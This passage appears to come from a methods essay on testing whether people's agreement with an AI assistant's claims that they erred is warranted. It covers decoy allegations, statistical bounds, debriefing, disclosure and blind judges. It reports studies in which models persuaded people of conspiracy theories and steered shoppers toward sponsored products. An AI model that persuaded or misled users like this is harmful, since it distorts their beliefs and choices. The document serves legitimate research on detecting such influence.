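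The study can't show how often people would accept equally good reasons for a false account, because no participant read any. The inverted charts came without reasoning, and the reasoning participants did read always supported the model's actual answer. The researchers could have tested this by taking statements on which the model and the participant agreed, and having the model argue from the same chats for a score three points lower. If the man who gave up his 5 had also given up several of those answers, his change of mind about his country would be very weak evidence that his first answer was a mistake.

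The study also had no group that reconsidered its survey answers without reading anything. The researchers recruited only twenty participants, with an average age of 23, through their own networks. The participants judged a description of their values rather than a claim that they had made a mistake. Thirteen ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, but that only shows how they saw the model. The model's answers were within one point of the participants' answers 64% of the time, compared with the 44% expected from two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random.

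### What a difference of 20 points implies

Suppose a designer runs the four-group trial with 200 people in each group and gets these invented results.

| Group | People who say the choice was a mistake |
|---|---|
| Real allegation | 140 (70%) |
| Decoy | 100 (50%) |
| Defence | 30 (15%) |
| No explanation, flagged choice | 60 (30%) |
| No explanation, sound choice | 20 (10%) |

People agree with real allegations 20 percentage points more often than with decoys. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance if the designer repeated the trial, is

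√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.048.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 9 points, so it runs from about 11 to 29 points. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many people.

The designer can also work out a minimum for how many of the real allegations are true. Let q be the share that are true, t the share of people who agree when an allegation is true, and f the share who agree when it is false. Then the overall rate of agreement with real allegations is

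0.70 = q × t + (1 − q) × f.

The decoys supply an estimate of f. If people agree with false real allegations as often as they agree with decoys, then f is 0.50. The designer doesn't know t, but it can't be more than 1, so

0.70 ≤ q + (1 − q) × 0.50,

which rearranges to q ≥ (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. At least 40% of the real allegations are true.

If 80 of the 200 allegations are true, all 80 people concerned agree, and half of the other 120 people also agree, there are 80 + 60 = 140 agreements. With fewer than 80 true allegations, the total could not reach 140. At most 60 of the 140 agreements are therefore wrong, so at least 57% are right.

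These are minimums. If only 80% of people agree when an allegation is true, two-thirds of the allegations must be true to produce the same result. The figures also come from samples, and allowing for chance in both groups gives a 95% interval for the minimum of about 23% to 53%. A careful designer would therefore claim that roughly a quarter of the allegations are true, and perhaps many more.

In the group that received no explanation, 30% of people thought the flagged choice was a mistake, compared with 10% for the sound one. This is the same 20-point gap as with explanations. The explanations raised agreement by 40 points whether or not the choice was sound, so they made people more likely to agree but no better at telling the two kinds of choice apart. A designer who ran only the first two groups would probably have credited the explanations with the whole gap.

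Similarly, people in the defence group were 55 percentage points less likely to call the flagged choice a mistake than people who heard the allegation. So for at least 55 people in 100, whether they call the choice a mistake depends on which side the assistant argues.

### When decoys are less convincing

The 40% depends on decoys being as convincing as the assistant's own false allegations, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. An assistant flags choices that look like mistakes, so its false allegations are usually about choices that look bad. Ruth's home plan, for example, looks bad to anyone who sees only that she pays $300 for protection worth $100. A choice that the designer picks for a decoy because it is sound will often look sound too, so people will more easily reject an allegation about it.

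This table shows how the conclusion changes with the true rate at which people agree with real allegations that are false, if the designer still sees 140 agreements out of 200.

| People who agree with a false real allegation | Fewest real allegations that could be true, of 200 | Most agreements that could be wrong, of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 |
| 50% (the same as decoys) | 80 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 90 |
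| 70% | 0 | 140 |

If the decoys are 10 points too easy to reject, the minimum falls from 40% to 25%. If they are 20 points too easy, the result is compatible with every allegation being false. Decoys that are harder to reject than real false allegations are less of a problem, because they only make the minimum lower than it needs to be.

Some decoys may be true by accident, perhaps because a person's baseline was wrong. If people agree with true allegations at least as often as with false ones, this also makes the estimate cautious, because the accidental truths raise agreement with decoys and so lower the minimum.

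The assistant's own errors are a better source of decoys. The designer withholds the baselines from the assistant, lets it flag mistakes, and then checks its allegations against the records. The claim that Ruth's home plan broke her own rule would fail this check, because her savings couldn't have covered a $1,500 bill. It would make a good decoy, since the assistant raised it as a real mistake and the records show that it is false.

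The same check can test the assumption directly. Suppose the records contradict 30 of the 200 real allegations, and 18 of those 30 people agreed anyway. That rate is 60%, higher than the 50% estimated from the decoys, so the designer should probably use the lower minimum. But 30 people is a small sample, and the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 78%. The allegations that records can contradict may also differ from the rest, especially when the rest are about what people want.

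### Explanations with nothing in them

People may agree with an allegation because there was an explanation, and not because of what was in it. A fifth group can test this by reading an empty explanation, which has the length and tone of a real one but gives no reasons. Ruth might read:

> Based on a careful look at this decision and its circumstances, your choice of home plan was a mistake. Taken together, several relevant considerations did not support it.

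An explanation is empty if the designer could reuse it for someone who made a completely different choice by changing only the name of the choice. This one would work just as well for a pension or a holiday. It is like a placebo pill, and the random persona that participants found pleasant and general was somewhat empty in the same way.

Suppose 62% of people agree with a real allegation after an empty explanation, 70% agree after the full one, and 30% agree after none. Then 32 of the 40 points the explanation added came from a confident verdict in the right format, and only 8 came from the reasons. This wouldn't be very surprising, since Landes and colleagues found that a proper argument for a selfish option influenced people no more than a restatement of the dilemma.

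The designer should also pair decoys with empty explanations. If reasons help people recognise the truth, replacing an empty explanation with a full one should raise agreement with real allegations more than agreement with decoys. If it raises both equally, the reasons persuade people without helping them tell real allegations from decoys.

### Agreeing to please the researcher

Participants may also say yes because they think the researcher wants them to, which economists call experimenter demand. This differs from deference to the model, which the trial is supposed to measure, because Ruth would still defer to the assistant at home, where there is no researcher to please.

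de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, have a method for limiting how much this could matter. The researcher deliberately creates demand by telling some participants that he expects one kind of behaviour and others that he expects the opposite. If people respond to what they believe he wants, and his open hints are at least as strong as whatever they would have guessed by themselves, then their undistorted behaviour lies somewhere between the two results.

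Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which de Quidt and colleagues take as a sign that these effects are usually modest. For a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly, that is about 6 or 7 percentage points. According to a World Bank blog post, the experiments had around 19,000 participants, mostly from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk.

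In the trial, the designer could tell some people in each group that he expects most participants to agree with the assistant, and others that he expects most to disagree. Suppose this gives the following results.

| | Told that he expects agreement | Told that he expects disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with a real allegation | 73% | 66% |
| Agree with a decoy | 54% | 46% |

If demand raised or lowered both rates together, the difference between them would stay near 20 points. In the worst case, people would resist real allegations and accept decoys to please the designer, or do the reverse. The difference could then be anywhere from 66 − 54 = 12 points to 73 − 46 = 27. At 12 points, the minimum share of true allegations falls from 40% to 12/46, or about 26%.

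People who suspect that a study contains false allegations may reject anything that sounds slightly off, to show that they weren't fooled. In this plausible worst case, agreement would fall more for false allegations than for real ones, and the assistant would look better than it is.

The 0.13 figure may not apply to allegations. The tasks measured things such as patience, attitudes to risk and behavior in games with money. In an earlier version of the paper, de Quidt and colleagues report that sensitivity to demand varied with the task, the participants and how attentive they were. Admitting a mistake to a researcher who seems to be waiting for it could be more sensitive to demand than splitting money, so the designer should measure the effect in his own trial.

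### Deceiving people and telling them afterwards

A decoy can do harm because it is a lie about someone's own life, meant to convince her, from a system she may trust. Some of the effects in the studies of choice blindness and false memories lasted after the experiment, so Ruth might go on believing that she is careless with money. She might also act on the decoy and buy the phone insurance.

An ethics board should review the trial. The false allegations should concern only small choices that people can reverse, because telling someone that she was wrong to leave her husband or to refuse an operation could hurt her badly, even if the designer corrected it an hour later. Participants should have no way to act on an allegation until the session is over.

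People can consent to some deception in advance if the designer tells them that some of the explanations may be wrong and that he will tell them afterwards which ones he knows to be false. This warning will probably lower agreement, but the comparison between groups is still fair if everyone reads it. The agreement rates will be too low to describe ordinary users, who don't get such a warning every time they open the assistant.

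A more open version tells participants that exactly half of the allegations are false and asks them to identify which ones. Nobody is deceived about the purpose, and the test measures how well people can spot false allegations when they are trying to. People are less alert in everyday situations, though, so they would presumably accept more false allegations than participants do in this version.

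The debriefing should come at the end of the session, from a person or a fixed text rather than the assistant that told the lie. It should tell Ruth that the claim about her phone was false, that the designer chose it because it was false, and that her own baseline contradicts it. If it says only that "some of what you read was untrue", she may think the untrue part was something else. The designer should then ask her once more whether the choice was a mistake. If she still says yes, someone should talk to her about it.

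People who heard a real allegation need a debriefing too, and theirs is harder to write because the designer usually doesn't know whether the allegation was true. It would be wrong to let them think he has confirmed it merely because it wasn't a decoy. He can tell them that the assistant raised the allegation on its own, that nobody has verified it, and how many people in the trial agreed with false allegations.

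## Asking again later and using blind judges

Ruth's answer straight after an explanation shows only what she thinks while the explanation is fresh. Once she has agreed that she made a mistake, a designer can run four more checks. He can ask her again after a delay, or after telling her what the assistant was designed to achieve. He can give her a new choice of the same kind to make without help. He can also have judges compare her original choice with her revised one without knowing which is which.

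### Asking again after a delay

A delay removes some of the influences that make people agree in the moment, such as a fluent explanation or the wish to end a conversation. The designer asks the same question a month later without repeating the explanation. He also asks people who never received an explanation, because answers change over time anyway, as the Cornell students' did between their two sessions.

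Suppose 70% of people agree with an allegation at first and 45% agree a month later, while the group without an explanation stays at 30%. The explanation raised agreement by 40 points at first and by 15 a month later. Some who changed their answers probably never believed the allegation, but others may have forgotten a good reason for it. To tell the two groups apart, the designer can show everyone the plain odds and prices and ask a third time. Those who had only forgotten the facts should agree again.

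The remaining 15 points may not all be agreement that people reached by their own standards, because persuasion can last too. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and others, which Landes and colleagues describe, short conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the researchers found no significant change in that effect two months later. A model's influence can therefore outlast any delay a designer is likely to use, so Ruth's agreement could last two months and still be the result of the assistant's influence. Influence also lasted in the choice-blindness experiments, where people's later choices sometimes followed preferences that the experimenter had swapped.

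Evidence does seem to matter for persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the conspiracy conversations and found that they became much less effective when the model had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Halving the length of the replies made no credible difference. A model can also supply evidence for false claims, so belief in those may last too.

### Whether false beliefs last as long

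Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for it or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects were about equally strong, but 16% of people shifted by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

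Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. But accurate claims can still mislead people. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The assistant's true remark that Ruth pays $300 for protection worth $100 could mislead people in the same way.

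These experiments measured how strongly a model can instil a false belief, but not how long the belief lasts, because the researchers corrected the people they had misled as soon as they had measured the effect. Decoys have the same limitation, since a designer needs to debrief participants at the end of the session and can't leave them believing a known falsehood for a month to see whether the belief lasts.

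He can partly avoid this problem by waiting to check the assistant's own allegations against the baselines until he has the delayed answers. Participants would know from the start that nobody had verified what they were told. He could then compare how long participants kept agreeing with allegations that the records contradict and with those that the records support.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest existing evidence. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. The chatbot's side therefore depended on the person's first answer, not on the merits of the case. Ratings shifted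 in both directions, and both shifts were still there two weeks later among the 47 people who came back.

When people answer twice, their extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle, and in this design that shift would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out this explanation, but the study is small. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so asking Ruth whether the assistant influenced her probably wouldn't reveal much.

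The chatbot also slightly changed how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, but overall this effect had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues think the effect was weak because they had instructed the chatbot to argue about immorality, not punishment. The side effects of a conversation may therefore fade over time, while the view the chatbot was instructed to argue for remains.

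| Experiment | What the model argued | Effect straight away | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello's 2024 experiment | Against conspiracy theories | Belief fell by about 20% | No significant fading after two months |
| Teng and colleagues | For stricter moral judgments | Average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 | 4.7 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | For more lenient ones | Average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 | 6.8 after two weeks |
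| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | For or against a conspiracy theory | Up 13.6 or down 12.1 points | Not measured for false beliefs |

A false account of why Ruth bought insurance might last longer than a false belief about a public event, though no one seems to have tested this. Someone who is wrong about the event may later come across a correction, but nobody is likely to contradict the assistant about Ruth's motives.

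### Asking again after disclosure

Disclosure is a practical version of Robert Young's test of whether a person stands by a view once she knows how she acquired it. The designer might tell Ruth that the developer rewarded the assistant for cutting users' bills, and that the assistant chose the less flattering description of her plan. He then asks her again, without arguing for or against the allegation.

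Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did something similar with shoppers. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers each pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and the researchers promoted these in different ways. Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. After learning the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, they made that decision again.

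| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | People who picked one | Change in the share who kept their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them higher | 22.4% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that argued for them | 61.2% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
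| Chatbot that argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | About −5 points |

Before disclosure, 30% to 39% of the people in each group kept their book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, because people valued the books they had been steered towards as much as others valued theirs. Most of those who kept a book stood by it after disclosure.

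They may be right about how people felt, but this is a reason to be wary of disclosure as a test. Judging by the difference between the first and third rows, the arguing chatbot changed what about 39 people in 100 picked. Suppose 35 in every 100 kept their book and were as likely as everyone else to have picked a sponsored one. Then about 21 kept a sponsored book, compared with about 8 if they had used the search engine, so roughly 13 kept a book they had picked because of the chatbot. Disclosure reduced the number of people who kept their book by only about 5. Even if all 5 were among those 13, most of the 13 still kept theirs.

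The alternative was also $1, not a different book, so someone could decide she would have been happier with another novel and still prefer the one she had to a dollar. When the designer asks Ruth again, he should therefore offer her the original plan back.

A withdrawn agreement is hard to interpret too. People who had seen the warning and the labels already knew that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, yet they reacted to the disclosure as strongly as people who hadn't seen them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned much more from the final disclosure than from the labels. They also attribute the declines to reactance, or resistance to a perceived attempt at control. Ruth might take back a correct agreement because she is annoyed with the company.

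Disclosure can also persuade people in the other direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used a model to raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory, then told them that the model had misled them and had another copy of it rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. That is a good outcome for a debriefing, but in a check it would make a true allegation look false, so the designer should disclose the assistant's aims without adding a rebuttal.

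If the designer makes the disclosure before the debriefing, the most useful result is a comparison between people who heard real allegations and people who heard decoys. Suppose disclosure lowers agreement with real allegations from 70% to 63%, and agreement with decoys from 50% to 30%. The remaining agreement is better evidence than before, because disclosure removed a larger share of the false agreement. As with warnings, if both rates fell by the same proportion, Ruth's agreement would be no more informative.

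### A fresh choice without help

People can keep saying they made a mistake and never act on it. Giving Ruth a new choice tests whether she now applies the standard she supposedly recognised. She must make that choice without the assistant, or she may just follow its advice again.

An AI system's influence often doesn't carry over to new questions. In the BIT trial, people who had used AI advice did no better than others when they answered new questions without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) similarly found that conversations with a model lowered people's belief in misinformation but left them with no lasting skill at judging it for themselves.

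*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment run after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another run after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, a conversation with a model lowered belief in people's own conspiracy theories about the event by about 7 points. Evidence that the effect carried over to later events was mixed. When a second gunman targeted Trump two months after the first, people who had had the conversation were less likely to think that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later, although general conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower among people who had had those conversations.

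In the second experiment, Costello, Rabb and colleagues looked at whether the people whose beliefs had changed most during the first conversation believed less in the later conspiracy. They treat this analysis as suggestive, because something else about those people could have affected both. A designer would have the same problem if he found that people who agreed readily with the assistant also bought different insurance the next year, since they might already have been thinking of switching. He could avoid this by randomly assigning people to hear the allegation or not, then comparing their new choices.

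A fresh choice is most informative when Ruth would pick one option by her own standard and another by the assistant's conclusion. Ruth wrote in her baseline that she doesn't insure against losses she can pay from savings, and that she had $900. The assistant claimed that her home plan broke this rule, and she agreed. The designer could offer her two new choices in which the lower deductible costs more each year.

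| New choice | What her rule favours | What "low deductibles waste money" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Dental plan with a $200 or $700 deductible | $700, because she could pay either | $700 |
| Flood policy with an $800 or $2,500 deductible | $800, because she couldn't pay $2,500 | $2,500 |

If she picks the high deductible both times, she has probably adopted the assistant's conclusion instead of noticing that she had broken her own rule. If she picks $700 for the dental plan and $800 for the flood policy, she is following the rule she wrote down. That rule also favours her original home plan, so her new choices contradict her agreement that she had made a mistake.

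A person can also fail this check after admitting a real mistake. If fear did lead Ruth to choose against her better judgment the first time, it may do so again.

### Blind judges

People may rate a revised choice more highly just because they know it is the revision. Blind judges don't have this bias, since they see both versions in random order. A trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, used blind judges to assess changes that people made after AI feedback.

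Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, studied peer reviews of papers submitted to the conference. The team randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback. An AI system commented on remarks that were vague, rude or mistaken, such as a request for something already in the paper. Reviewers received these comments about an hour after submitting and could ignore them.

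Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the feedback's effect, because the first figure leaves out reviews that the system classed as needing no comments, while the control group includes such reviews. Even if none of the selected reviewers who got no feedback revised, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly caused many of the revisions.

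To find out whether the revisions were improvements, two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is a strong result, but it covers only reviews whose writers had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviews that received feedback weren't revised.

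The judges may also have been responding to length. Reviews that people revised after feedback grew by 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who evaluate reviews are strongly biased by their length. Including revisions from the control group would have helped, since reviewers who reread their work without feedback may improve it too.

The model that wrote the feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also judged whether reviewers had adopted each suggestion, and counted 12,222 adoptions. The team labeled 222 of the suggestions themselves and agreed with the model on 92% of them. When they rechecked the mismatches, they decided that most were their own errors. A model can probably be trusted to detect whether someone rewrote a sentence, but letting Ruth's assistant judge whether she had admitted a mistake would be much riskier.

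The system also screened its own feedback. The model checked the comments for accuracy and removed petty ones. Four automated tests, also run by language models, then rejected feedback that only praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's author, repeated the original remark or had the wrong format. Over 96% of feedback passed. None of the four tests checked whether the criticism was right, so its accuracy depended on the model's check of its own work.

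### Better by whose standard

The judges' preference doesn't show that the reviewers had made mistakes by their own standards. The system's standard for a good review came from conference guidelines and known complaints about lazy reviewing. A reviewer who wrote two short remarks may have said all she thought the paper deserved. If she then added detail because of the system's feedback, her review became more useful to the authors, but she may never have wanted to write a longer one.

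One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" After feedback that the paper already gave results for the Llama 2-7B model, he changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. He may have missed the results and then thought of something else to ask, or he may have meant Llama 3 all along and worded it badly. The revised question is clearer either way, but he had misread the paper only if he missed the results.

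Another reviewer complained that a paper had tested its method on too few visual tasks. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in almost word for word. A judge who prefers the revised review is choosing it mostly for text the system wrote.

In the trial, reviewers selected to receive feedback did not, on average, change their scores for the papers any differently from the control group. They seem to have accepted advice on how to express their criticisms without deciding that they had misjudged the papers. The system also rarely commented on misunderstandings, which are the errors that reviewers would most readily recognise as their own.

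Blind judges could come closer to Ruth's standards if they had her baseline, meaning the reasons, rules and savings she recorded before the assistant spoke. If they saw only the two home plans, many would probably pick the one that costs less on average. The designer should give them the baseline and ask which plan fits it better. He should leave out anything she wrote afterwards, because a phrase like "protection worth $100" would reveal which plan was the revision. The judges would still depend on the baseline being accurate, and they couldn't settle a question that it doesn't cover.

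### When the checks disagree

An allegation is about what Ruth wanted when she chose, so if the checks conflict, the verdicts of judges who rely on her baseline should usually count for more than her later answers, which may reflect a new preference. In this table, "revised" means her fresh choice follows the standard she now says she holds, and a dash means either result is possible.

| After a delay | After disclosure | Fresh choice | Blind judges with her baseline | Likeliest reading |
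|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Revised | Prefer the revision | The allegation has good support, if people who heard decoys don't produce the same pattern |
| Agrees | Agrees | Revised | Prefer the original | She has a new preference; her old choice fitted what she wanted then |
| Agrees | Agrees | As before | Prefer the revision | She may have made a mistake that she still can't help making, or she may accept the standard only in words |
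| Agrees | Withdraws | – | Prefer the revision | The allegation may be true, and she may be reacting to the company's motives |
| Agrees | Withdraws | – | Prefer the original | Her agreement probably rested on trust in the assistant |
| Withdraws | – | As before | Prefer the original | The explanation probably produced her agreement, and its effect wore off |
| Withdraws | – | As before | Prefer the revision | She may have forgotten a good reason; show her the facts again without a verdict |
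| Withdraws | – | Revised | – | The conversation may have changed her habits without convincing her that she was wrong before |
| Agrees | Agrees | – | Can't tell | The baseline doesn't cover the point, and her lasting agreement can't fill the gap |
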